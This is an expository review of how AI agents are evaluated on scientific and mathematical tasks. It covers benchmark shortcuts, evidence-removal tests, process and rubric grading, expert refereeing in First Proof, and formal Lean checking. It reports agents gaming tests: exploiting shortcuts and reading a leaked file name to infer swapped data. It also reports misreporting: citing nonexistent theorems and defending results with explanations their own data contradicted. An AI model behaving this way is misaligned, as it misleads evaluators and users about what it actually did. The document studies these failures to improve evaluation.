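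Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options from multiple-choice questions and having a language model compare the free-form answer with the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model grading this way agreed almost perfectly with a program that checks the mathematics (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the correct option for problems they could not solve without options.

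### Changing the evidence, or taking it away

Zhang and Li altered the data behind 18 BAISBench questions about gene activity in individual cells. In one version, they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the relevant gene. In another, they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell. They also made harmless changes, such as reordering the cells, to see how much answers varied when the evidence stayed the same. For each version, they calculated a statistic to confirm that the change had worked.

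Even small leaks could spoil the test. During development, one agent read an old file name stored inside a compressed file and discovered that the researchers had swapped some data. Zhang and Li then rewrote every file, including the originals, in the same way.

Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data at all. When the researchers removed only the evidence for the answer, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit.

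The 12-point difference between 95% and 83% doesn't mean that the data mattered for only 12% of the answers. An agent might know an answer already but still change its mind if the data disagreed. Zhang and Li therefore counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if it met three conditions:

- the agent answered correctly with the original data;
- it changed its answer, or said the data were insufficient, when the evidence was missing;
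- it switched to the newly supported answer when the evidence was reversed.

Only 41% of answers met all three. The agents also ranked very differently on this measure than on accuracy.

A test of a single run cannot show whether an agent would repeat a remembered answer if the data changed. Two agents can take exactly the same steps on the original data even though only one of them would change its answer to fit new data. A grader that sees only the original run must give both the same score, even if it reads every step.

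The third condition is arguably too strict. If a dataset suggested that PECAM1 marked a different cell type, a biologist might reasonably suspect a labelling error and keep the textbook answer. Zhang and Li's measure would count that as a failure. Their experiment with hidden gene names avoids this problem, because the agent can't recognise the genes. On ten tasks, hiding the names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data but had often favoured what they already knew.

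These percentages may not hold for BAISBench as a whole. A simple statistic from the supplied data could settle only 22 of its 193 discovery questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the data didn't support the official answers.

Designers can also limit the value of prior knowledge from the start. The prompts in *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, require agents to inspect the data; general knowledge of the field should not be enough. *BioStudyBench* (2026) uses studies published after each model's knowledge cutoff and pairs each run with one that has no data, to record what the model answers without the data.

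### Stronger hidden checks

A hidden check can expose work that merely satisfies the tests an agent can see or predict. In the LDL problem, the analysis that adds 30 mg/dL for people who report taking statins gives an average of 123.12, only 0.03 from the reference answer. The average is this close because two mistakes cancel. The added amount is a poor correction for statins, and the analysis ignores who came for the blood test. If Li and Ho had graded only the average, the analysis would have passed. Grading the variant's effect as well exposes the mistakes, because 4.77 is far from 9.96.

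Stronger tests can change how agents rank on software benchmarks. In SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix faults in real programs, and some fixes that still contained bugs had passed the original tests. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that adding tests changed the leaderboard positions of 41% of agents on SWE-bench Lite and 24% on SWE-bench Verified.

*FrontierPhysics* grades research tasks in two stages. A response must first pass a verifier, and a reviewing agent then decides whether the work is acceptable. The reviewer can fail a response that the verifier passed, but it can't restore a correct one that the verifier rejected. Its judgement may also depend on the model used, so the paper compares decisions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same runs. Extra checks also need auditing, because strict tests can easily reject correct work, as the faulty tests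 in SciCode show.

### Whether agents failed for the intended reason

A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts, or that it tests the intended ability. *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, by Wu, describes a task that asked agents to simulate photosynthesis and gas exchange in a leaf. Wu's agent examined the reference solution and found that it failed the checks badly after some scientifically reasonable changes, such as using a different constant. The instructions had not named the model of photosynthesis that the reference solution used.

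Wu decided to name the model but not give its equations or constants. An agent with internet access would still have to find and implement them, which Wu considers part of the scientific work. The essay calls a task hard if a correct expert has to work to pass it, and valid if that expert can pass. It doesn't report how agents performed after the change, so the example illustrates the standard but doesn't show that the fix was enough.

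By that standard, one failure in the LDL problem is debatable. An analysis that makes the main corrections but doesn't adjust for age, sex, body mass and ancestry gives an effect of 10.63, so it fails. The prompt doesn't mention these adjustments, and 10.63 is closer to the 10.8 used in the simulation than the reference answer is. Geneticists commonly adjust for such factors, but some experts might think this analysis deserved to pass.

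*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), the successor to GeneBench, uses a more systematic check, requiring agents' failures on each problem to be spread over several decisions. If nearly every agent fails at the same point, the problem tests one difficult step, or perhaps one unclear instruction, instead of a whole analysis. Eleven outside experts also reviewed 84 candidate problems. One found a reference solution that incorrectly implemented a standard method for estimating genetic correlations. Another found a reasonable way of estimating ancestry that the grader would have rejected. Li and Ho corrected both problems. Of the original 103 problems, they withdrew three and substantially redesigned 54.

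Some failures are clearly informative. In one *FrontierPhysics* task about how a physical system behaves at different scales, agents found several possible solutions but couldn't tell which were physically relevant. They failed at scientific judgement, which an end-to-end research task should test.

### How shortcuts bias a comparison

Shortcuts turn into selection bias when they are more common in the task set than in the target population and some systems use them more than others. Suppose that Systems A and B can each solve 40% of tasks properly. A shortcut exists in 30% of the benchmark's tasks, and when a system can't solve one of these properly, A finds the shortcut 80% of the time and B finds it 20% of the time. If m is the share of tasks a system can solve, q the share with a shortcut and f its chance of finding one, its expected score is

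m + q(1 − m)f

This assumes that shortcuts are equally common in tasks the system can and can't solve. A scores 54.4% and B scores 43.6%, a difference of 10.8 points between two equally able systems.

The covariance formula gives the same result if tasks with and without shortcuts count as different kinds. Real problems can have shortcuts too, so suppose 5% of tasks in the target population have them. A's advantage on those tasks is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 36 points. The share of tasks with shortcuts is 25 percentage points higher in the benchmark than in the population, so the benchmark overstates A's lead by 0.25 × 36, or 9 points. The remaining 1.8 points from shortcuts would also appear in the population, although a laboratory that cares about sound reasoning wouldn't want to reward them either.

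Evidence suggests that shortcuts can change model rankings. Chandak and colleagues found that the order of several models changed significantly when they removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. This shows that a multiple-choice ranking may not predict which model would do better without options. It doesn't prove that the models were exploiting cues, because answering freely also tests a somewhat different ability.

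Closing shortcuts can introduce its own bias. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes a system that has agents attempt scientific tasks, then uses their traces to revise the tasks and close the shortcuts the agents found. If all the agents come from one developer, the process may miss shortcuts that only another developer's agents would find. The benchmark would then favour the other developer's agents, much as an adversarial filter can.

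OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) says that OpenAI used its own models to test and harden the problems, and suspected that this would bias the benchmark against them. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless scored 28.7%, compared with 16.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another developer in the comparison. This hardening is unlikely to explain the GPT model's lead. Running the trace audits with agents from several developers would make it less likely that shortcuts remain open to only some of them.

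## Judging the reasoning as well as the result

An agent can avoid every shortcut and still reason badly. For example, it may do all the work a task describes, misread one of its measurements and still reach the right answer. Outcome grading would pass this agent because it checks only the answer, while process grading also examines the steps.

Reasoning is valid if its steps support the conclusion, given the evidence available to the agent. This is looser than validity in logic, where the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true.

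Suppose an agent has to identify the metal ions in a solution. If a reagent bottle is mislabelled, the agent could reason validly from its tests and still name the wrong ion. Valid reasoning also doesn't have to resemble a human's. An agent could simulate all 32,767 possible mixtures of 15 ions and keep the only one that fits every observation. No chemist would work that way, but the observations would support the conclusion.

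An agent's written reasoning can also be valid without accurately describing how it reached its answer. The agent might remember the answer from a textbook exercise and then write a sound argument for it. A written trace may also omit reasoning that affected the answer. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that models trained on nonsense steps can still give right answers.

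### The argument for grading the process

If agents sometimes reach correct results through bad reasoning, and such results tend to fail when conditions change, then a score that counts only results overstates how reliable an agent will be elsewhere.

In one of the careless analyses of the LDL cholesterol problem, two mistakes cancelled and left the average almost exactly right, which illustrates the first premise. The same mistakes would probably not cancel in a study with different attendance or statin use.

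The second premise doesn't always hold. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. The limit is correct even though that theory was wrong. A wrong explanation does most harm when someone uses it to decide where else the result applies.

Process grading adds the most when the task set leaves out conditions found in the target population. If a benchmark already tests agents under those conditions, their failures there lower the score, so outcome grading does not overstate their performance.

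Let m be the share of tasks a system passes, r the share of those passes that rest on bad reasoning, and d the share of the badly reasoned passes that would fail under new conditions. If all the sound passes carry over and no failures turn into passes, the score under the new conditions is

m(1 − rd)

Suppose d is 50%, so half of the passes that rest on bad reasoning would become failures under the new conditions. System A passes 70% of tasks, but 30% of its passes rest on bad reasoning, so its score would fall to 59.5%. System B passes 65% of tasks, with bad reasoning behind 5% of its passes, so its score would fall to 63.4%. Outcome grading would rank A first, although B would do better under the new conditions. Two studies from 2026 give partial evidence about how common bad reasoning is and how much it matters.

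### Right results with wrong explanations

In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulated light detector in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. The simulation used Geant4, a toolkit for modelling how particles pass through matter. A muon travels in a straight line, and light from one short stretch of its track reaches the detector first, in a sharp burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The fraction of an event's photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one is therefore higher for muons, which makes it one good way to tell the two apart.

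Eulig proposes judging such work on three separate axes:

- task outcome, meaning whether the result is correct;
- mechanism fidelity, meaning whether the explanation is right wherever the agent claims it applies;
- epistemic honesty, meaning whether the agent states its limits and changes its mind when the data contradict it.

Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 20 runs, five with each of four prompts, and two Gemini 2.5 models carried out eight more. In four of the Claude runs and three of the Gemini runs, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism".

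Three of the four Claude cases came from the open-ended prompt, and all three contained the same mistake. The agents counted photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span instead of in the first nanosecond. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, the fraction of photons in this window averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents took this to mean that electrons produce the sharper burst of early light.

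In fact, the electron events contained about eight times as many photons as the muon events, so a few late arrivals stretched the time span and left nearly all the other photons in its first quarter. The fraction of photons arriving in the first nanosecond was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the reverse of what the agents had inferred. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event had only about four photons, the agents' measure was 0.51 for each.

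These runs support both premises. The difference at 10 metres was real, the explanation was wrong, and the difference vanished at a greater distance. However, the wrong explanation concerned a supporting result, the faulty fraction. In all three runs, the agents led with other measures, such as the median arrival time.

The fourth Claude case shows that an agent can check one claim against its data and then fail to check another. The prompt included a false statement that electrons have the higher early fraction. All five agents with this prompt computed the fraction and rejected the statement. One of them then chose the overall spread of arrival times as its best measure. It argued that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the light over 10–15 nanoseconds, even though its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

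The agents didn't choose the one-nanosecond fraction in any of the five open-ended runs, but they used it correctly in all five runs where the prompt gave its formula and the physics behind it. If the prompt made no difference, a split this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. The agents could evidently carry out an analysis that they hadn't thought of. Their success with the formula is weaker evidence about how well they reason, because the prompt supplied most of the reasoning.

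Eulig claims only that this kind of failure exists, and 28 runs of one simulation can't support more than that. One person classified the runs after they had finished, and the classification involves judgement. The conference abstract of *Position* counts four of the eight Gemini runs as cases of this failure, whereas the full paper counts three. The full paper treats another Gemini run as an ordinary failure because the run's own data did not support the result it claimed.

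Eulig also proposes a check that needs only the agent's claim. A reviewer uses the explanation to predict what would happen under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it, then compares the prediction with a simulation. This check flagged four of the seven cases. Recomputing the one-nanosecond fraction flagged the other three, but a reviewer can do that only if they already know the right measure. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs, so flagging all seven doesn't show how many new cases they would catch. Passing the checks also doesn't prove that an explanation is right.

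The first check is an outcome test of the explanation. A benchmark could include it by asking agents to predict what will happen at several distances and scoring the predictions, without anyone reading a trace.

### How often agents ignore evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with tasks in eight domains. In four, including molecular simulation and operating an atomic force microscope, the agent mostly has to follow a known procedure. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, identifying ions in a solution, and working out a hidden electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between.

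The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in total. Each model used two simple harnesses. One, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning along with its tool calls, and the other uses a structured format for the calls.

To study the reasoning, they turned a little over 600 of the ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, then drew links between them. A hypothesis can lead to a test, a test produces evidence, and evidence can inform a judgement or contradict a hypothesis. A link from one hypothesis to another marks an update. The researchers then searched the graphs for predefined patterns, such as untested hypotheses, which have no link to a test, and ignored evidence, which the agent collected but never used.

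| Share of traces in which the agent | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never updated a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

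In one run, Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester, and the simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. Claude wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester, but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

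That is plainly bad reasoning, but the figure of 68% is harder to interpret. According to Science News, it is the share of traces in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of missing each observation, it would still miss at least one observation in about 68% of traces with 22 observations. The annotation rules also label every tool output as evidence, including routine messages that may need no response.

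The annotation method could exaggerate the failures too. The instructions told Claude to leave out any link it was unsure about, and a missing link makes evidence look ignored or a hypothesis look untested. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of its annotations, but they seem to have judged the labels and links it supplied, which would not reveal how many it missed. Claude also annotated its own traces along with those of its competitors, though there is no obvious sign of favouritism, as it found ignored evidence most often in its own. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent about how often revision followed contrary evidence. The rates in its text are 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while those in its table are the 41% and 21% above.

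The GPT-4o version is from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is from September 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for the agents that now lead scientific benchmarks.

A more basic problem is that the analysis gives no success rates for runs with and without each pattern. The comparisons it does allow are mixed. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces from the procedural domains, where they generally did best, and in 60% of those from the hypothesis-driven domains, where they did worst. Claude was the most successful of the three models and also the most likely to ignore evidence. Revising a hypothesis after contrary evidence looks like a better sign of ability, since Claude did it most often, but a comparison of only three models is weak evidence.

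### What the variance figures measure

Ríos-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the agents' success rates. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, the harness for 1.5%, and the amount of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1%. They conclude that the base model determines how well an agent performs, and that better harnesses alone won't fix its reasoning.

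The researchers estimated "reasoning ability" from each model's answers to 20–25 short reasoning questions per domain, not from the graphs. The 41.4% therefore shows that models that do well on those questions also tend to do well on the longer tasks, but not that testing hypotheses or using all the evidence leads to success.

The 1.5% is an average effect across models, and the statistical model has no term for a harness that suits one model better than another. Such differences can be large. On the separate steps of a task to build catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS scored 27% with ReAct and 98% with the other harness, while Claude scored 100% and 96%. Formatting errors, which affected 41% of GPT-OSS's traces, may explain much of the gap between its two scores. The study also left out more elaborate harnesses, such as those in which several agents check one another's work.

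Ríos-García and colleagues argue that outcome-based evaluation can't detect the reasoning failures they describe. But it can detect some of the resulting unreliability. When they repeated the spectroscopy and ion-identification tasks, the chance that every attempt would succeed fell below 5% within four to six attempts. A laboratory could learn from these outcomes alone not to trust a single run, but would need the traces to find out why the agent was unreliable.

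### When a verified result is enough

Opponents of process grading can point out that science has never required ideas to come from good reasoning, and that a lucky guess is still a discovery if it survives a proper test. Philosophers distinguish how someone came to a claim (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification).

The case for judging only the result is strongest for proofs that a computer has checked. If an agent tries a million nearly random combinations of steps until Lean accepts one, the finished proof still contains valid reasoning. If the formal statement matches the intended problem, marking the proof down because the agent's notes were confused would only make the score less accurate.

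The same reasoning applies to any answer that is easy to check completely. If an agent factors a large number, multiplying the factors shows whether the answer is correct. Eulig also accepts outcome grading for some empirical work, such as a classifier that will run on the same kind of data its developers used to validate it.

The case for judging only the result weakens as a claim extends further beyond what anyone has checked. A test at 10 metres can verify that a measure separates muons from electrons at that distance. If the agent claims that the measure works at every distance, the test covers only part of the claim, and a reader needs the explanation to judge the rest. Evaluators could check more distances, examine the explanation or do both. Additional checks are usually easier to score objectively than an explanation, but for many scientific questions nobody can run every check needed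 to cover the claim.

### Rubrics for intermediate steps

A process rubric gives points for particular steps as well as the conclusion. In FrontierScience's ten-point research rubrics, an item might require a specific equation, an explanation of a mechanism or the correct final result.

The pass mark of seven lets a response pass despite a small mistake, but the rubric can penalise a valid approach that its writer didn't expect. One task asks how a weak base and a mild oxidant convert a polymer into a form that can conduct electricity. The rubric's writer described the expected mechanism only as "proposed", but the rubric gives one point for suggesting that the base and the oxidant form a charge-transfer complex and another for describing how that complex starts the reaction. A response that defended a different mechanism would lose both points, even if a chemist found its argument convincing.

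Losing two points wouldn't fail an otherwise perfect response. But a response that takes an unexpected route and skips four one-point steps scores six and fails, even if its conclusion is correct. A response can also pass with the wrong final result if that result is worth three points or fewer.

The grader, GPT-5, is not allowed to correct this. Wang and colleagues instruct it to treat the rubric as the gold standard even when its own analysis supports the answer over the rubric. This makes grading more consistent and stops the model from substituting its own judgment, but also enforces any mistake the rubric writer made. Rubric writers could reduce the problem by accepting any valid derivation of a key result, but GPT-5 would then have to judge which derivations are valid.

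The pass mark can also change which system ranks higher. A system that earns 6.5 points on every task passes none of them, while one that earns eight points on half the tasks and two on the rest passes 50%, although its average is only five. Small grading differences also matter near the pass mark. The guidelines for rubric writers allow human and model graders to differ by up to half a point, so a response that an expert would pass with seven points could get 6.5 from a model grader and fail.

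Rubrics may also favour some writing styles. A system that spells out every intermediate equation has more chances to earn points than one that gives a shorter, equally sound derivation. If developers train their models to write in different amounts of detail, this biases comparisons between the models.

### Scoring a graph of formulas

To avoid penalising an agent for leaving out routine steps, *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) represents each reference solution as a graph, with an arrow from each formula to those that depend on it. A program compares the agent's formulas with those in the graph. It replaces constants and units with standard forms, gives random values to all the variables except one, and checks that both formulas give the same solutions for the remaining one. As the physics audit showed, the program rejects many correct answers.

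When a formula matches, the agent receives credit for it and for every formula that leads to it in the graph. If F is the set of reference formulas, M the set that the agent matched and Anc(M) the set of formulas that lead to those, the score is

|M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|

Suppose a problem asks for the period of a weight on a spring, and the reference solution has four formulas in a chain:

1. F = −kx
2. a = −kx/m
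3. ω = √(k/m)
4. T = 2π√(m/k)

An agent that writes only the last formula scores 100%, because the other three lead to it. Another agent could use conservation of energy to find the weight's speed at each point, then add up the travel times. It would never write the first three formulas, but it would also score 100% if it reached the right period.

An agent that takes an unexpected route loses marks for correct work when its final answer is wrong. If an agent on the reference route writes the first three formulas, then loses a factor of two and gives the period as π√(m/k), it scores 75%. An agent that uses energy and makes the same mistake in its last line scores zero, although its earlier work was just as good.

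Zhao and colleagues prove that theirs is the only scoring rule that credits every matched formula and everything that leads to it, and nothing else. But the proof takes the reference solution's graph as given, so it doesn't show that work that follows a different route deserves fewer marks.

This method can't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. Every formula in the graph leads to a final answer, so an agent that gets the final answers right receives full marks even if its derivation is nonsense. The method mainly separates agents that nearly solved a problem from those that made no progress. That is useful for finding out where agents fail, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust their correct answers.

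Another approach is to build the graph from the agent's response. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) does this for questions about what would happen if some fact were different. It extracts the causal links that the response asserts and scores whether each is valid. It also uses a rubric to score separately how well the response explains the outcome. On the first score, a response doesn't lose marks just for taking an unexpected route, and it can lose marks for a faulty link even when its conclusion is right. But the grader can't compare the steps with a reference solution, so it has to know enough about the subject to judge each link.

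## What expert checking costs and how far it can be automated

A referee grading a research-level proof has to follow an argument that may differ from every published one. Only a few specialists can do this for a given problem, so their time limits how large such a test can be. First Proof, a project that research mathematicians set up to test AI systems on the kind of problem they work on, ran three rounds in 2026. Its unusually full records of the last two rounds show how much expert time grading takes and what graders find.

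### A first round without grades

The first round began in February, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). Each had a proof of about five pages or less that its author had not made public. The team put the answers online in encrypted form and released them about a week later. They had earlier tried roughly 20 questions on Google and OpenAI models and dropped any question for which the models found an existing answer that its author had missed.

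The team goes too far in describing the questions as drawn from "the true distribution" of questions that mathematicians are working on. Most are lemmas from larger projects whose main results were beyond the AI systems of the time, and all had short proofs that somebody had already found. They are closer to a sample of short, solvable steps in research mathematics.

Anyone could attempt the questions, and nobody formally graded the answers. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. OpenAI said it had sometimes suggested that its model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* points out that this broke the project's rules.

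### Thirty referees for 39 proofs

For the second batch, the organisers ran every test themselves and recruited referees. Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They also wrote a statement in advance about the main idea of the proof and how hard it had been to find. One expert refereed each human proof before the organisers chose the final ten.

The preliminary tests acted as a filter, since none of the public models tested had solved any of the ten problems. One of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also the base model of Momus, an entry from Princeton. The other three entries relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organisers hadn't been able to test under their privacy conditions. The filter may therefore have put Momus at a disadvantage, but probably only a small one, since the organisers discarded just two problems at that stage, both because published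 work came close to answering them.

Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and sent each solution to two or three referees. Thirty referees, three for each problem, then met at Harvard for two days. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. An error counted as minor if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix it without further review. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict per solution, and the top two ratings counted as passes.

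| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions or reject | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 3 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the sixth problem because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service, so there were 39 solutions instead of 40. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the system's developers, reports that the system solved six of the other nine problems at about $350 per problem, while GPT-5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 per problem. ProofCouncil spent $951 on a metric geometry problem that no system solved.

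The referees found that the systems often worked through routine steps in careful detail but skipped the hardest ones. On the metric geometry problem, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. On a problem about weighted random sums, two systems attributed their key lemmas to sources that don't contain them, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas. In another proof, a reader from outside the field could easily have missed the error, which was to claim that a property holds everywhere when the cited result gives it only almost everywhere.

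Some correct proofs also had citation problems. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. Two of them copied details as small as his labels without citing his paper. In total, the referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

Some verdicts depended on how the referees interpreted the problem. The random-sums problem is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds, and nobody has the full answer. The contributors' proof covers values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of fractions and disproved it for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees accepted this with minor revisions because the mathematics was correct and partly new. A checker that only compared it with the contributors' solution might have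 rejected it.

First Proof gave each referee "modest research funding" (*First Proof Second Batch*). The funding came partly from unrestricted donations by AI companies, including OpenAI, whose model was tested. Blind grading and published referee reports limit any influence the donations could have had. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

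### A penalty for wrong proofs

A wrong proof can take longer to referee than a right one, because the referee has to find the gap and decide whether anyone could fill it. On one problem in the second batch, the referees spent a lot of time trying to prove a claim that ProofCouncil had wrongly attributed to the literature. They thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

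The scoring of the third batch, in October 2026, took account of this burden. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for a system that gave no answer or acknowledged that its result was only partial. They scored exposition and attribution separately. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of 2p − 1. Submitting a proof therefore has a higher expected score than giving no answer only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

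Thirty experts graded five systems on ten new problems, whose human proofs ran to at most 12 pages. A solution passed if its average score for correctness was at least 0.5. Jiang and colleagues give these results, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models:

| System | Main models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
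| GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Counting passes gives a system no credit for holding back a bad proof. First Proof's chart of the results shows, for example, that Siege submitted nothing for some problems. If each pass earned 1 point and each failed submission lost 1, a system that passed three problems, failed two and left five unanswered would score 1. A system that passed four and failed six would score −2, although it solved one more problem. A mathematician who has to read everything a system produces might reasonably prefer the first system.

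With only ten problems, the gap between ProofCouncil and Astra is weak evidence that one is better. If the two were equally good, a difference of two or more problems would arise by chance at least half the time. The gap between either of them and Humanize is far too large to be chance. First Proof (2026) treats this larger gap as evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind in research mathematics than in other areas. But part of it could come from the Humanize harness rather than its model, Kimi K3, since no other entry used that model.

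ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, both well below their June entries. According to First Proof's announcement, each also solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil's figure seems to count the problem for which it had submitted nothing as solved, because the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved it. The problems and scoring had also changed, so comparing the two rounds gives only a rough measure of progress. Writing and citation lagged behind correctness. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

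### The cost of a thousand tasks

Ten problems are too few to separate systems of similar ability, but a larger test would need far more referees. With 1,000 tasks, five systems and two referees for each answer, the organisers would need 10,000 referee reports.

The second batch gives a rough idea of how long that would take. If all thirty referees worked on both days, they spent a total of 60 days on between 78 and 117 reports, or roughly half to three-quarters of a day per report. At that rate, 10,000 reports would take about 5,100 to 7,700 days, which is 23 to 35 years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $500 a day, the work would cost $2.6 million to $3.8 million. Running Astra once on 1,000 such problems would cost about $3,600 at its October price, and even ProofCouncil would cost less than $200,000.

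These figures cover a single attempt at each task. Averaging over five attempts would require 50,000 reports. Abouzaid and colleagues also estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable problems a year. At three each, producing 1,000 problems would take more than 300 mathematicians a full year.

Checkers for open-ended research in other fields can be even harder to find, because the best judges of an answer may be the few people who have worked on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. People who have worked on a question know where its difficulties are, though they may favour their own approach. Two questions are enough to show that finished engineering doesn't guarantee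 acceptable research, but far too few to compare systems.

### What a formal proof certifies

Formal proof checking can remove most of the work of expert checking. According to Liu, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with Claude and written as about 17 million lines of Lean. No team of referees could read that much, but Lean can check every line, so a person only needs to check the statement and the definitions it uses.

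Experts have to check each formal statement only once, however many systems attempt it. For 1,000 tasks and two reviewers, that means 2,000 reviews instead of 10,000 reports, and repeated attempts add no further reviews. Adamczewski and Bloom could run extra attempts at their Erdős problems partly because Lean did the grading.

Checking the statement still matters. A theorem about all even primes greater than 2 is true whatever it concludes, because there are no such primes. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants that mechanically confirmed 398 defects, including vacuous theorems like this one and statements with counterexamples. Lean also has a placeholder that lets a file compile with a step unproved, and some weaker automatic checks have accepted files with such gaps.

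Checking statements takes longer when systems choose their own. About 42% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but Liu reports that critics questioned whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

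A formal proof may also cover only part of a paper. For one group of OpenAI's results on the volumes of convex bodies, the Lean files include some geometric bounds but not the related inequalities for functions. Lean also can't check whether a result is new, clearly written or properly credited, and many of the First Proof solutions fell short in these respects.

### Model graders and error detectors

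A language model can grade a written proof against a rubric without anyone translating it into Lean. This is a much weaker check than Lean provides, because the grader may share the flaw that led the system to write a bad argument. Small error rates can also add up over a long proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a project's proof about numbering the vertices of trees with at most seven leaves. The proof rests on 1,587 recorded facts, and no person has checked it. If each fact had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong despite passing the automated verifier, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 80%.

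Measuring how often a model grader is wrong requires expert grades. *QEDBench* (2026) collects them for university-level proofs, with specialists scoring each proof on a six-point scale from 0 to 1. It then compares two rubrics for the model graders, one that follows the conventions of a particular course and one that requires fundamental correctness by an expert's standards. This can separate the effect of the rubric from that of the grader. But GPT-5.2 Pro wrote both rubrics and Gemini 3.0 Pro verified them, so a misconception shared by these models could affect both.

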